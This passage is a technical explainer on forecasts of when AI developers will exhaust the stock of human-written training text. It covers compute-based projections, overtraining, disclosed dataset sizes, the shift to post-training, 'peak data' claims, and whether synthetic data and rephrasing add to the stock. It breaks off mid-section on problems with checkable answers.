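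The historical trend cannot continue forever, even with unlimited text, because training on larger datasets takes more compute. Limits on chip production, electricity and money could slow the growth of compute. The other forecast therefore starts from the compute $C(y)$ expected for the largest training run in year $y$, and calculates the dataset size $D$ using the rule for compute-optimal training, $D = \sqrt{20C/6}$.

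The values of $C(y)$ come from a 2022 Epoch AI projection based on past trends in training compute. The projection covers a wide range of outcomes, including some in which developers spend up to 1% of the world's economic output on compute. The resulting dataset sizes stay close to the historical trend until about 2030 and then grow more slowly.

This forecast can also be used to estimate dataset sizes that developers keep secret. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra at around 5e25 FLOP each. The formula converts this to about 13 trillion tokens, similar to the largest published datasets of the time.

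The final projection averages the probabilities that the two forecasts assign to each dataset size in each year. For example, if the historical forecast gives a 60% chance that the largest dataset will exceed 300 trillion tokens by some year, and the compute forecast gives 40%, the projection gives 50%. Averaging probabilities keeps the extreme outcomes of both forecasts, which averaging the two dataset sizes would partly hide. Villalobos and colleagues combined the forecasts because the historical trend is simpler but conflicts with reasonable assumptions about compute.

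The median full-use date is 2028, at a training compute of about 5e28 FLOP. The formula confirms the amount of text:

$$\sqrt{\frac{20}{6} \times 5 \times 10^{28}} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{14}$$

or about 400 trillion tokens, which matches their estimate of the stock in that year. The date is also plausible. A run of 5e28 FLOP is 1,000 times larger than the estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and with fivefold growth a year compute takes 4.3 years to grow that much. Starting in early 2024, this again gives 2028.

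Villalobos and colleagues give an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when the stock will be fully used. The simple formula reproduces most of this range. A stock of 100 trillion tokens with 3.0-fold growth gives January 2026, and a stock of 1,000 trillion with 1.9-fold growth gives January 2031. Each of these dates requires both values to be at the edge of their ranges, which is unlikely. However, the formula also leaves out any slowdown in compute growth, which would make late dates more likely.

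The interval extends further after the median than before it because slower growth shifts the date more than faster growth does. Lowering annual growth from 2.4-fold to 1.9-fold delays full use by 17 months, while raising it to 3.0-fold brings full use forward by 8 or 9 months.

### How overtraining changes the date

The compute forecast assumes that developers train their largest models compute-optimally. Overtraining by a factor of $m$ multiplies the text needed by $\sqrt{m}$, or about 2.2 for $m = 5$. Since datasets grow about that much each year, developers reach full use about a year earlier. More exactly, if compute grows fivefold a year, the date moves forward by

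$$\frac{\ln m}{\ln 5}$$

years. This is 1 year for fivefold overtraining and 2.9 years for hundredfold overtraining. The published dates agree with this calculation. Villalobos and colleagues expect full use in 2027 with fivefold overtraining and in 2025 with hundredfold overtraining.

Overtraining also lowers the compute at which developers run out of text. By the same formula, fivefold overtraining on 400 trillion tokens takes about 1e28 FLOP, a fifth as much as compute-optimal training. The published figure is 6e27, which corresponds to about 320 trillion tokens, so the study's two calculations do not seem to use quite the same stock.

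To judge how much overtraining to expect, Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of a developer's profit. The developer chooses the number of parameters $N$, the dataset size $D$ and the price per token $P$ to maximise

$$I(P - 2N) - 6ND$$

Here $I$ is the number of tokens that users buy, $2N$ is the compute cost of producing each one, and $6ND$ is the cost of training. The total compute for training and serving users is fixed. Demand depends on quality and price:

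$$I = I_0\,L^{-r}\,P^{-h}$$

$L$ is the part of the model's error that more parameters or text could remove, $r$ is how strongly users respond to lower error, and $h$ is how strongly they respond to lower prices. Since the error of compute-optimal models falls roughly as $C^{-0.15}$, $r$ must be about 7 or more for extra training compute to increase profit.

With $r = 7$ and $h = 1.1$, the most profitable model is almost compute-optimal. Raising $h$ to 2 makes fivefold overtraining the best choice, because a smaller, cheaper model is more profitable when customers care more about price. With $r = 10$ and $h = 2.4$, the best degree of overtraining rises with compute and reaches about 100-fold at 5e25 FLOP. The researchers considered fivefold overtraining reasonable, but they chose these values of $r$ and $h$ rather than measuring them from sales.

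The September 2027 date calculated from Llama 3 already includes some overtraining, so subtracting another year for it would be wrong. Meta later trained the much larger Llama 3.1 405B on almost the same amount of text, and Epoch AI lists it at only 39 tokens per parameter, compared with 214 for Llama 3 70B. The largest training run can therefore grow without a matching increase in the largest dataset.

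Overtraining by a fixed factor moves the full-use date only once, but if that factor keeps rising, datasets grow at a faster yearly rate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, in models whose parameters anyone can download, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models use about 20 times the ratio recommended in 2022. If the ratio kept growing 3.1-fold a year and compute grew fivefold a year, datasets would grow about 3.9-fold a year ($\sqrt{5 \times 3.1}$).

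This is close to the 3.7-fold growth that Epoch AI gives for language datasets, so rising overtraining could explain why that figure is higher than 2.4. But it probably exaggerates the trend for the largest models, which developers overtrain less. The spread of mixture-of-experts models also raises the ratio even if datasets stay the same size.

### What happens after full use

Once the largest dataset equals the stock, developers can still train larger models on the same text, a strategy called undertraining. Villalobos and colleagues estimate how much it would help by holding the text at 300 trillion tokens and adding parameters. In the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the removable error is

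$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The study takes its values from *Chinchilla Scaling*, where $A$ is 482.01, $B$ is 2085.43, $\alpha$ is 0.3478 and $\beta$ is 0.3658. With 300 trillion tokens and 15 trillion parameters, the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the first term is 0.0126 and the second is 0.0106, for a total of 0.0232. Adding parameters shrinks only the first term, so the removable error cannot fall below 0.0106. The table's last column, calculated from the formula, gives the increase in compute that would achieve the same error if developers could keep adding text at 20 tokens per parameter.

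| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Removable error | Equivalent compute increase with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 2.7e28 | 0.0232 | None |
| 150 trillion | 2.7e29 | 0.0162 | 7-fold |
| 1,500 trillion | 2.7e30 | 0.0131 | 25-fold |
| 15,000 trillion | 2.7e31 | 0.0117 | 46-fold |
| No limit | No limit | 0.0106 | 83-fold |

Developers could therefore approach but not reach the study's upper limit of two further orders of magnitude. Each gain would also take more compute. The first tenfold increase in compute is worth a sevenfold increase under normal scaling, but the next is worth only about another 3.3-fold. Villalobos and colleagues expect undertraining to use two to three orders of magnitude more compute and to sustain progress, at a falling rate, for three to six years. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would increase by that much in about three to four years,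 so progress would last six years only if compute grew more slowly.

The ceiling on the gain from undertraining hardly depends on the size of the stock. In compute-optimal training, too few parameters and too little text contribute about equally to the removable error, so a model of unlimited size trained on the same text would cut that error roughly in half. Under normal scaling, halving it takes about 50 times as much compute with these fitted values, or about 100 times if the error falls as $C^{-0.15}$. With a larger stock, developers would have to rely on undertraining later, but they could still gain about the same amount from it.

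The size of the gain is uncertain because the formula was fitted to much smaller models. The largest of these had a little over 16 billion parameters, and the largest datasets had 500 billion tokens. The table starts with about 900 times as many parameters and 600 times as much text. The standard error of $B$ is also large, at 1293, more than half its value.

The calculation also treats the 300 trillion tokens as fresh, although about two-thirds of that figure is an allowance for training on the same text more than once. Lovelace and colleagues found that repetition does more harm when a model is large relative to its distinct text. A model with 1,500 trillion parameters would have about 0.07 distinct tokens per parameter, roughly the lowest ratio that Xu and colleagues tested in their small experiments. Overfitting could therefore end the gains earlier than in the table, unless developers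 use strong regularisation.

On the other hand, developers could use extra compute for more than enlarging a single model. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) defines the lowest error that any form of additional training could achieve with a fixed body of text. The 2024 calculation covers only one way of approaching that limit. Ensembles and stronger regularisation are others, and better methods might get closer to it with the same text.

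*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares how three training recipes improve as the amount of text grows. In the fitted formulas, the error above a minimum falls as $A/D^{\alpha}$, where $A$ depends on the recipe and $\alpha$ is between 0.23 and 0.24 for all three. If two recipes have the same $\alpha$ and the same minimum error, the better one is equivalent to having

$$\left(\frac{A_2}{A_1}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

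times as much text, where $A_1$ belongs to the better recipe. This factor is the same for small and large datasets. A recipe that lowers $A$ by 15% would be worth about twice as much text, which would delay full use by nine or ten months at 2.4-fold growth. The paper calls this analysis preliminary, and the fits are noisy, so it isn't yet clear that gains measured on small datasets would carry over to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

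## Why have the estimates changed, and how have they fared?

In October 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected training datasets to catch up with the stock of high-quality text in about 2024. In June 2024 they moved the date to 2028, mostly because they had widened their definition of usable text. Since 2025, the datasets that developers disclose have grown much more slowly than the revised forecast assumed, but several of the largest developers keep theirs secret.

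### The 2022 forecast

Villalobos and colleagues at first sorted text by source and counted it in words. Their high-quality stock consisted of books, scientific papers, computer code and the selected web text that developers usually mixed with them. They estimated 0.32 to 4.2 trillion words of code, 0.6 to 1 trillion in papers and 0.62 to 1.8 trillion in digital books. The upper figure for papers is 170 million papers multiplied by an average of 6,000 words.

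The midpoints of these ranges, taken on a logarithmic scale, add up to about 3 trillion words. Books, papers and code made up 30% to 50% of the high-quality text in the datasets of the time. If the share is 40%, the total stock of high-quality text is about 7.5 trillion words, or 9.4 trillion tokens.

The 2022 paper defined the low-quality stock so broadly that it included recorded speech, and estimated its size in five ways. The first two rows below are the paper's per-person figures multiplied by 8 billion people and 5 billion internet users.

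| Method | Estimate in words |
|---|---|
| Speech that passes through a digital device | 1,300 to 21,000 trillion a year |
| Text that internet users write | 50 to 500 trillion a year |
| YouTube, Twitter and blogs, scaled up to the whole internet | 8.9 to 110 trillion a year |
| New text in Common Crawl | 8.3 to 44 trillion a year |
| Indexed web | 10 to 1,000 trillion in total |

The middle values of the yearly estimates differ by a factor of about 270, mainly because people say far more than they publish. Some inputs were also rough. For Twitter, the paper assumed 10 to 50 words per tweet and estimated 2 to 20 trillion words a year, while the 2024 revision assumed 7 tokens per tweet and estimated 1.5 trillion tokens.

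For images, the paper counted one image per second of usable YouTube video and added photographs from social media, for a total of 0.29 to 1.6 trillion images a year. If the stock is about ten times the yearly amount, as in the 2024 population method for text, it comes to 3 to 16 trillion images. The paper also used an outside estimate of 0.05 to 0.2 trillion images in existence, which is less than the first method gives for a single year of uploads.

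The 2022 paper compared each stock with two projections of dataset size, one from past growth and one from expected compute. The table gives the median dates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Stock | Date from past dataset growth | Date from projected compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | Mid-2024 (mid-2023 to late 2025) | Early 2024 (early 2023 to early 2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
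| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

The choice of projection hardly matters for high-quality text, because datasets were already close to the size of that stock. It matters more for low-quality text, which would last long enough for the expected slowdown in compute growth to make the compute-based exhaustion date later. For images, the projection based on past dataset growth gives the later date, because image datasets had grown more slowly than the projected compute would allow.

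Villalobos and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that developers would exhaust high-quality text by 2026, which is close to the late end of the intervals. Their 2024 summary describes the same forecast as "by 2024", which matches the medians. The revision to 2028 therefore looks like a two-year delay when measured from 2026, but the medians moved by about four years.

### From 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

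Villalobos and colleagues now estimate the 2022 stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. They attribute the 30-fold increase in their estimate to counting filtered web text, which they say raised it fivefold, and counting repeated training passes over the same text, which raised it another two to five times.

Multiplied together, these factors give an increase of 10 to 25 times, which would yield 100 to 250 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion. The fivefold increase is probably too low, because it implies 50 trillion distinct tokens, half of the roughly 100 trillion behind the 2024 estimate. A tenfold increase and a threefold gain from repetition give the full 300 trillion.

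With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, each factor delays full use by its logarithm divided by ln(2.4):

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 2.4} + \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 2.4} \approx 2.6 + 1.3 = 3.9 \text{ years}$$

The wider definition of good text therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the delay, and repetition for the other third. The dates can be checked against Chinchilla, a model described in March 2022 and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If datasets grew 2.4-fold a year from that size, they would reach 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 and 300 trillion in mid-2028. The larger stock is enough to explain the new date without any change in the growth of datasets.

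The 2022 forecast was roughly right about how much text developers would use. By April 2024, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens exceeded the forecast's estimate of the entire stock of high-quality text. The predicted shortage didn't occur because Meta and others could use web text as well as books and papers, and the 2022 paper had mostly counted that web text as low-quality.

That paper's estimate for the indexed web had a middle value of about 100 trillion words, or 125 trillion tokens. The 2024 estimate of 510 trillion tokens is about four times as large because it assumes roughly ten times as many pages but much less text on each. But most of the text that the revision added to the usable stock was already known to the researchers, much as a mining company's reserves grow when a new method makes poorer ore worth extracting. The new date of 2028 falls between the old dates for high-quality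 and low-quality text, as one would expect if some of the low-quality text turns out to be useful.

### One trend, several dates

The table shows the effect of changing only the definition. Its calculations start from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and assume that datasets grow 2.4-fold a year while each stock stays the same size.

| Stock | Tokens | Multiple of Llama 3's dataset | Full-use date |
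|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality text as defined in 2022 | 10 trillion | 0.7 | November 2023 |
| Common Crawl, raw | 130 trillion | 8.7 | October 2026 |
| Public text, effective | 300 trillion | 20 | September 2027 |
| Indexed web, raw | 510 trillion | 34 | April 2028 |
| Whole web, raw | 3,100 trillion | 207 | May 2030 |

The largest stock is 310 times the smallest, but the projected dates for running out are only six and a half years apart. People who disagree by a few years about the date may therefore be thinking of very different bodies of text.

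The table mixes raw stocks with an effective one, so the dates are not fully comparable. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, each raw stock shrinks to 60% of its size and runs out seven months earlier. Common Crawl alone would then have lasted until March 2026, and the whole web would last until October 2029. The whole-web date assumes that a developer can obtain private messages and posts from every closed platform, so it is an upper limit and a poor forecast of what anyone will use.

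### Disclosed datasets since 2024

On the same trend, the largest dataset should have reached 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, 86 trillion in April 2026 and about 134 trillion in October 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3 matched the first figure, but no later model has a published figure above 36 trillion.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports 32 trillion training tokens for Flash, the smaller of its two models, and 33 trillion for Pro, the larger. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a multilingual model, strong in Korean, that was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Among smaller open models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 11.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and 6.1 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Both figures are totals for the training stages before post-training.

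| Model | Year | Training tokens | Share of the 300 trillion effective stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion | 5% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 22 trillion | 7% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 5% |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 11.2 trillion | 4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 6.1 trillion | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion | 11% |
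| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% |

The highest figure in the table is about a quarter of the size projected for October 2026. Some developers may have published somewhat larger numbers, but even 50 trillion tokens would be well under half of the projection. The highest disclosed figure grew only about 1.4-fold a year on average from Llama 3 to October 2026. If it kept growing at that rate from 36 trillion tokens, it would reach the effective stock of 300 trillion in late 2032, at the end of the published 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

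The median forecast of 2028 could still come true, but datasets would have to grow quickly again, by about threefold a year, to go from 36 trillion tokens to 400 trillion by the end of 2028. The forecasts from the most aggressive scenarios look less accurate. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to be fully used in 2025 if models were overtrained a hundredfold, but no dataset disclosed that year came close to that size.

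Developers also count training tokens in slightly different ways. Most report the number of tokens a model processed, which may include repeated passes, so the number of distinct tokens can be smaller. Different tokenizers also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Motif 3's developers calculate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers they compared. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a 20% difference changes the estimated date of full use by only two or three months, but it can change how models with similar datasets rank by size.

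About 70% of Motif 3's training data comes from Nemotron, a family of datasets from the chip company Nvidia. A developer can therefore train on almost 9 trillion tokens without itself collecting them from the web. This also means the datasets in the table overlap, so their sum is a poor measure of how much text developers have used between them.

### The datasets that developers keep secret

The companies that spend the most on training mostly do not publish these numbers. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose dataset sizes for some of their most resource-intensive models. It doesn't give a complete count, and its closest figure is for training code, which developers withheld for 80 of 95 notable models in 2025.

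Stanford HAI also reports a general decline in openness. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on how much they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Training data is one of the areas with major gaps in disclosure.

This secrecy probably makes the largest datasets look smaller than they are. The 6ND rule puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute at a little under 1e25 FLOP, about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model. It gives no number, but a compute-optimal run with Grok 4's estimated compute would need about 41 trillion tokens. The projected path was at 45 trillion when xAI released the model in July 2025.

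GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was probably close to the path as well. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Kimi K2 was trained with about 3e24 FLOP and GPT-4.5 with 100 to 200 times as much, or 3e26 to 6e26 FLOP. Compute-optimal training with that much compute takes 32 to 45 trillion tokens, compared with 31 trillion on the path at that time.

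These calculations assume that all the compute went into pre-training and that developers used 20 tokens per parameter. Fivefold overtraining would raise the estimate of Grok 4's dataset to about 92 trillion tokens, while spending a large share of the compute on post-training would lower it. So the forecast may have been accurate through mid-2025 for the largest models, even though most disclosed datasets were smaller.

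What has happened since is less clear. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would have reached about 3.7e27 FLOP by October 2026, but the largest that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP. Either developers have hidden much larger runs, or training compute has grown more slowly, and so has the need for text.

### Why more compute no longer means as much text

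The 2024 forecast converts compute into an amount of text by assuming that nearly all training compute goes into pre-training. That was a good approximation until late 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

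Developers then found better ways to use reinforcement learning in post-training. The model attempts a problem, such as a math question or a programming task, and the training program strengthens whatever led to a successful answer. The model writes most of the text, so developers need problems and ways to check answers, but much less new human writing.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with round numbers. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training, without spending more on post-training. Tripling post-training compute also helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In this example, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, while tripling the original pre-training would cost an extra $400 million.

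OpenAI therefore had good reason to put more post-training into a smaller model, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and post-training data. Competitors put OpenAI under pressure to release soon, especially because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Epoch AI inferred this account from outside estimates, since OpenAI doesn't publish the figures.

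The effect on text follows from the formula for compute-optimal training. If a share $f$ of the compute $C$ goes into pre-training, the dataset size is

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,fC}$$

Cutting pre-training compute tenfold reduces the text needed by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If compute then resumes growing fivefold a year, developers use up the available text about 1.4 years later than they otherwise would. Permanently splitting compute evenly between pre-training and post-training reduces the text needed by 29% and delays that date by about five months. The forecast is far off only if pre-training compute stays flat for years while developers use the added compute elsewhere.

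Pre-training compute for the best models has grown slowly so far. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold growth a year would have multiplied it by 56. If training text grows with the square root of compute, a threefold increase in compute takes about 1.7 times as much text, and a 56-fold increase takes about 7.5 times as much.

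*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the same break. OpenAI increased pre-training about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, but OpenAI quietly retired it. Since then, developers have concentrated on reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree about whether this will last. Epoch AI expected it to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Expanding post-training took little compute only because it started from such a small base. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute catches up in eight months. After that, tripling post-training takes about as much compute as tripling pre-training, so developers have less reason to neglect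 pre-training.

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford draws a different conclusion from the same limit. Using OpenAI's published results for reasoning models, he finds that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as 100 times more compute at inference, when the model answers a question. He therefore expects most further gains from this approach to come from letting models reason for longer, which requires no additional training text.

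If Epoch AI is right, demand for text will return with larger pre-training runs after a delay of a year or two. Compute could instead keep growing for a long time without a matching increase in datasets if Ord is right about where the gains will come from. But his comparison covers reinforcement learning and inference, and doesn't rule out a return to pre-training once inference becomes expensive.

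Slow growth in datasets is weak evidence that text has run out, because the costs in Epoch AI's example are enough to explain the shift to post-training. Developers would have chosen cheap post-training even with unlimited text. A shortage of good text could also be one reason for the shift, and Epoch AI says that limits on high-quality pre-training data could hold back the return to larger runs.

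Better data can also reduce the amount a developer needs. Stanford HAI says Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, is comparable on several benchmarks to Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times larger. It attributes this to pruning, deduplication and curation alone, which seems too strong because the Olmo 3 family also went through post-training on about 45 billion tokens. Olmo 3 also still trails Grok 4 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, scoring 78.1% to Grok 4's 92.7% in Stanford HAI's own chart.

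### Claims of "peak data"

Several prominent people in AI have said that training data has already run out. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the field had reached "peak data". He compared data to a fossil fuel and argued that compute keeps growing but there is only one internet.

In a livestream in January 2025, Elon Musk said that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" the year before, according to TRT World. In his view, developers could now add to their data only with AI-generated text.

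Taken literally, Musk's claim does not fit the estimates. A dataset of 36 trillion tokens is about a third of the roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens on the indexed web. That total excludes closed platforms, private messages and most printed books. Musk's company later trained Grok 4 on more data than any model before it, although some of that data may have been synthetic or repeated.

Sutskever's claim is easier to defend because it concerns growth. A developer can add the existing web to its dataset only once, and the web grows by perhaps 5% a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year. After the first full crawl, the developer can enlarge its dataset mainly by accepting poorer text or getting text from elsewhere. In this sense, data can peak well before any single training run uses the whole stock.

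The claims also make more sense if they refer only to the best text. If only 20 trillion tokens are excellent, as in the earlier illustration, a model trained on 33 or 36 trillion tokens must have repeated some of them or used ordinary text as well. Under the 2022 definition, there were 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and developers passed that limit in 2024 or slightly earlier.

Forecasts of a later limit usually refer to a larger stock. The 2028 date, for example, is for all usable public text, with repetition counted. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute said Musk's statement agreed with a recent paper suggesting that public data could run out by 2026. He may have meant the 2024 study, which gives 2026 as the earliest year of its interval and 2028 as its median.

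Researchers still cite the forecast loosely. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) says that high-quality public text will run out within a few years at current rates, and dates its source to 2022. The 2022 version predicted that this would happen in 2024, so the statement fits only the revised forecast, which kept the same main title.

Some people who expect a limit doubt that it will stop progress. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt AI scaling, according to Villalobos and colleagues.

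## Do synthetic data, images and video add to the stock?

The estimates so far cover text that people wrote, but developers also train on images, video and synthetic data, which models write. Counting these sources could change the estimate of how much data is left more than any refinement of the web estimate. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, doubling the number of web pages delays the date when training uses the full stock by only nine or ten months. But models can write as much text as a developer will pay for, and the estimate for video can vary a hundredfold depending on the rate used to convert it into an equivalent amount of text.

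According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is nearly twice what people would add to the indexed web in a year if it grew by 5%. Paying people to write more would be far less practical. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 88 trillion tokens a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with 1.7 billion parameters could rewrite that much existing text with about 6e23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

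The supply of synthetic tokens is therefore almost unlimited, but it isn't clear how many of them would improve a model.

### Model collapse

Models trained on the output of earlier models can get worse with each generation, an effect called model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated it in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023). They trained a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28, and the generated text became more uniform and less realistic. When they kept a tenth of the original articles in each generation, the models deteriorated much less.

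Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers would normally add synthetic data to human data, not replace the human data with it. They tested both approaches by training several generations of small language models on short children's stories. Prediction error rose with each generation when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed roughly level when it was added.

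A simple example explains the difference. Suppose a researcher estimates an average from a sample of real measurements, and the estimate has variance $V$. A computer then simulates a new sample of the same size around that estimate, and the researcher calculates the average again. If each new sample replaces the previous one, every round adds another $V$, so the variance after $k$ rounds is $kV$. If the researcher pools all the samples, the newest one makes up only $1/k$ of the pool and adds only $V/k^2$:

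$$V\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{k^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}V \approx 1.64V$$

After 100 rounds, counting the real sample as the first, replacement gives a variance of $100V$ and pooling gives $1.63V$. Pooling prevents collapse but is still worse than using the original sample alone. A hundred real samples would have given a variance of $V/100$. Synthetic data can therefore add nothing to the stock even when it doesn't cause collapse, unless the process that creates it brings in information from elsewhere.

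### Rephrasing existing text

In rephrasing, a model rewrites a human-written document in another style, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Most of the facts still come from the original.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rephrase pages from Common Crawl, then mixed the results with ordinary web pages. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained only on web text.

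Using a larger model to rewrite the text helped only up to a point. A model with 8 billion parameters produced better rewrites than one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion model and sometimes did worse. *BeyondWeb*, a study of rephrasing for training runs of trillions of tokens, found that the benefit of larger rewriters levels off earlier, at about 3 billion parameters.

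The 5- to 10-fold speed-up does not mean that the effective stock is 5 to 10 times larger. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, so part of the gain probably came from cleaning up poor pages, which the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already excludes. If rephrasing made all web text usable instead of a fifth of it, the stock would grow fivefold and the full-use date would come 1.8 years later. This is the most that cleaning up poor text could add, and much of that text contains little worth rewriting.

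Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, started from better text, a set of educational web pages, and counted the cost of rewriting:

$$C = 6ND + 4N_r R D$$

Here $N_r$ is the number of parameters in the rewriting model and $R$ is the share of training tokens that are rewrites. Each rewritten token takes $2N_r$ FLOP to read the source and another $2N_r$ to write. With a rewriter of 1.7 billion parameters, rewriting a token takes 11 times as much compute as training a model of 100 million parameters on it, but about 5% as much as training a model of 22 billion. This helps explain why the best share of rewrites rose with compute, from under 10% at 3e18 FLOP to 32% at 1e22.

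The researchers tested the forecast by training a 22-billion-parameter model on data that was 32% rewrites. Its average error on 16 collections of text was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model of the same size trained only on the original pages. It also predicted 10 of the 16 collections better than the rewriter did, although training the rewriter took about ten times as much compute.

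However, about a third of the gain came from one collection of computer code, and more than two-fifths came from five collections of social media and forum posts. Eight collections of encyclopedia, news, scientific and ordinary web text together contributed only about 4%. The rewriter had trained on large collections of code, so its rewrites probably passed on knowledge that the educational pages lacked. A developer that already trains on a lot of code would gain less.

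In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues removed most of this outside knowledge by limiting the human text to 5 billion tokens and training the rewriter on that same text. A stronger model supplied only 1,000 example rewrites, to teach the rewriter to follow instructions. Mixtures with rewrites still beat the best run on human text alone at every model size up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for 3 passes over the text to 71% with enough for 24. Rewriting may help because the varied wording makes the text harder to memorise, much as regularisation does.

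It is less clear whether rewriting helps much larger models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* used models of up to 600 million parameters to project that paraphrasing would stop helping beyond 7 billion. Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against this. But that model had plenty of human text and a rewriter with outside knowledge, so its success doesn't show that rewriting helps a model of that size once human text has run out. The gains were also smaller with another collection of web text, which suggests that good text benefits less from rewriting.

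### Generating new text

A model can also write from only a topic or an outline, without a source document. Kang and colleagues generated textbook chapters this way, using keywords from Common Crawl to vary the subjects. Models trained only on these textbooks had notably higher loss than models trained only on web text. Models trained on a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook the web-only models after about 20 billion tokens, but those trained on a mixture with two-thirds textbooks remained worse. The advantage of the one-third mixture seemed to shrink as models grew.

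Dohmatob and colleagues had earlier found that as little as 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a model with 124 million parameters. Kang and colleagues saw no such decline with rephrased text, but they considered their results with textbook-style text largely consistent with predictions of collapse. Their experiments covered only one generation, so they don't show what happens when models repeatedly train on each other's output.

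The difference between textbooks and rewrites makes sense, because a model that writes from memory can rearrange what it has learned but has no source to correct its mistakes or supply facts it lacks. Microsoft, which trained its Phi-4 model partly on textbook-style text, acknowledges that such text can be weakly grounded in fact and lead models to make more false statements.

Generated text can also stop improving models long before its volume approaches that of the web. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues (2025), in which a model with 123 billion parameters wrote mathematics material based on web documents. The gains from training models on this material levelled off at about 300 billion tokens, a thousandth of the effective stock of human text.

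### Problems with checkable answers

In mathematics, programming and games, a program can often check whether an answer is correct. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

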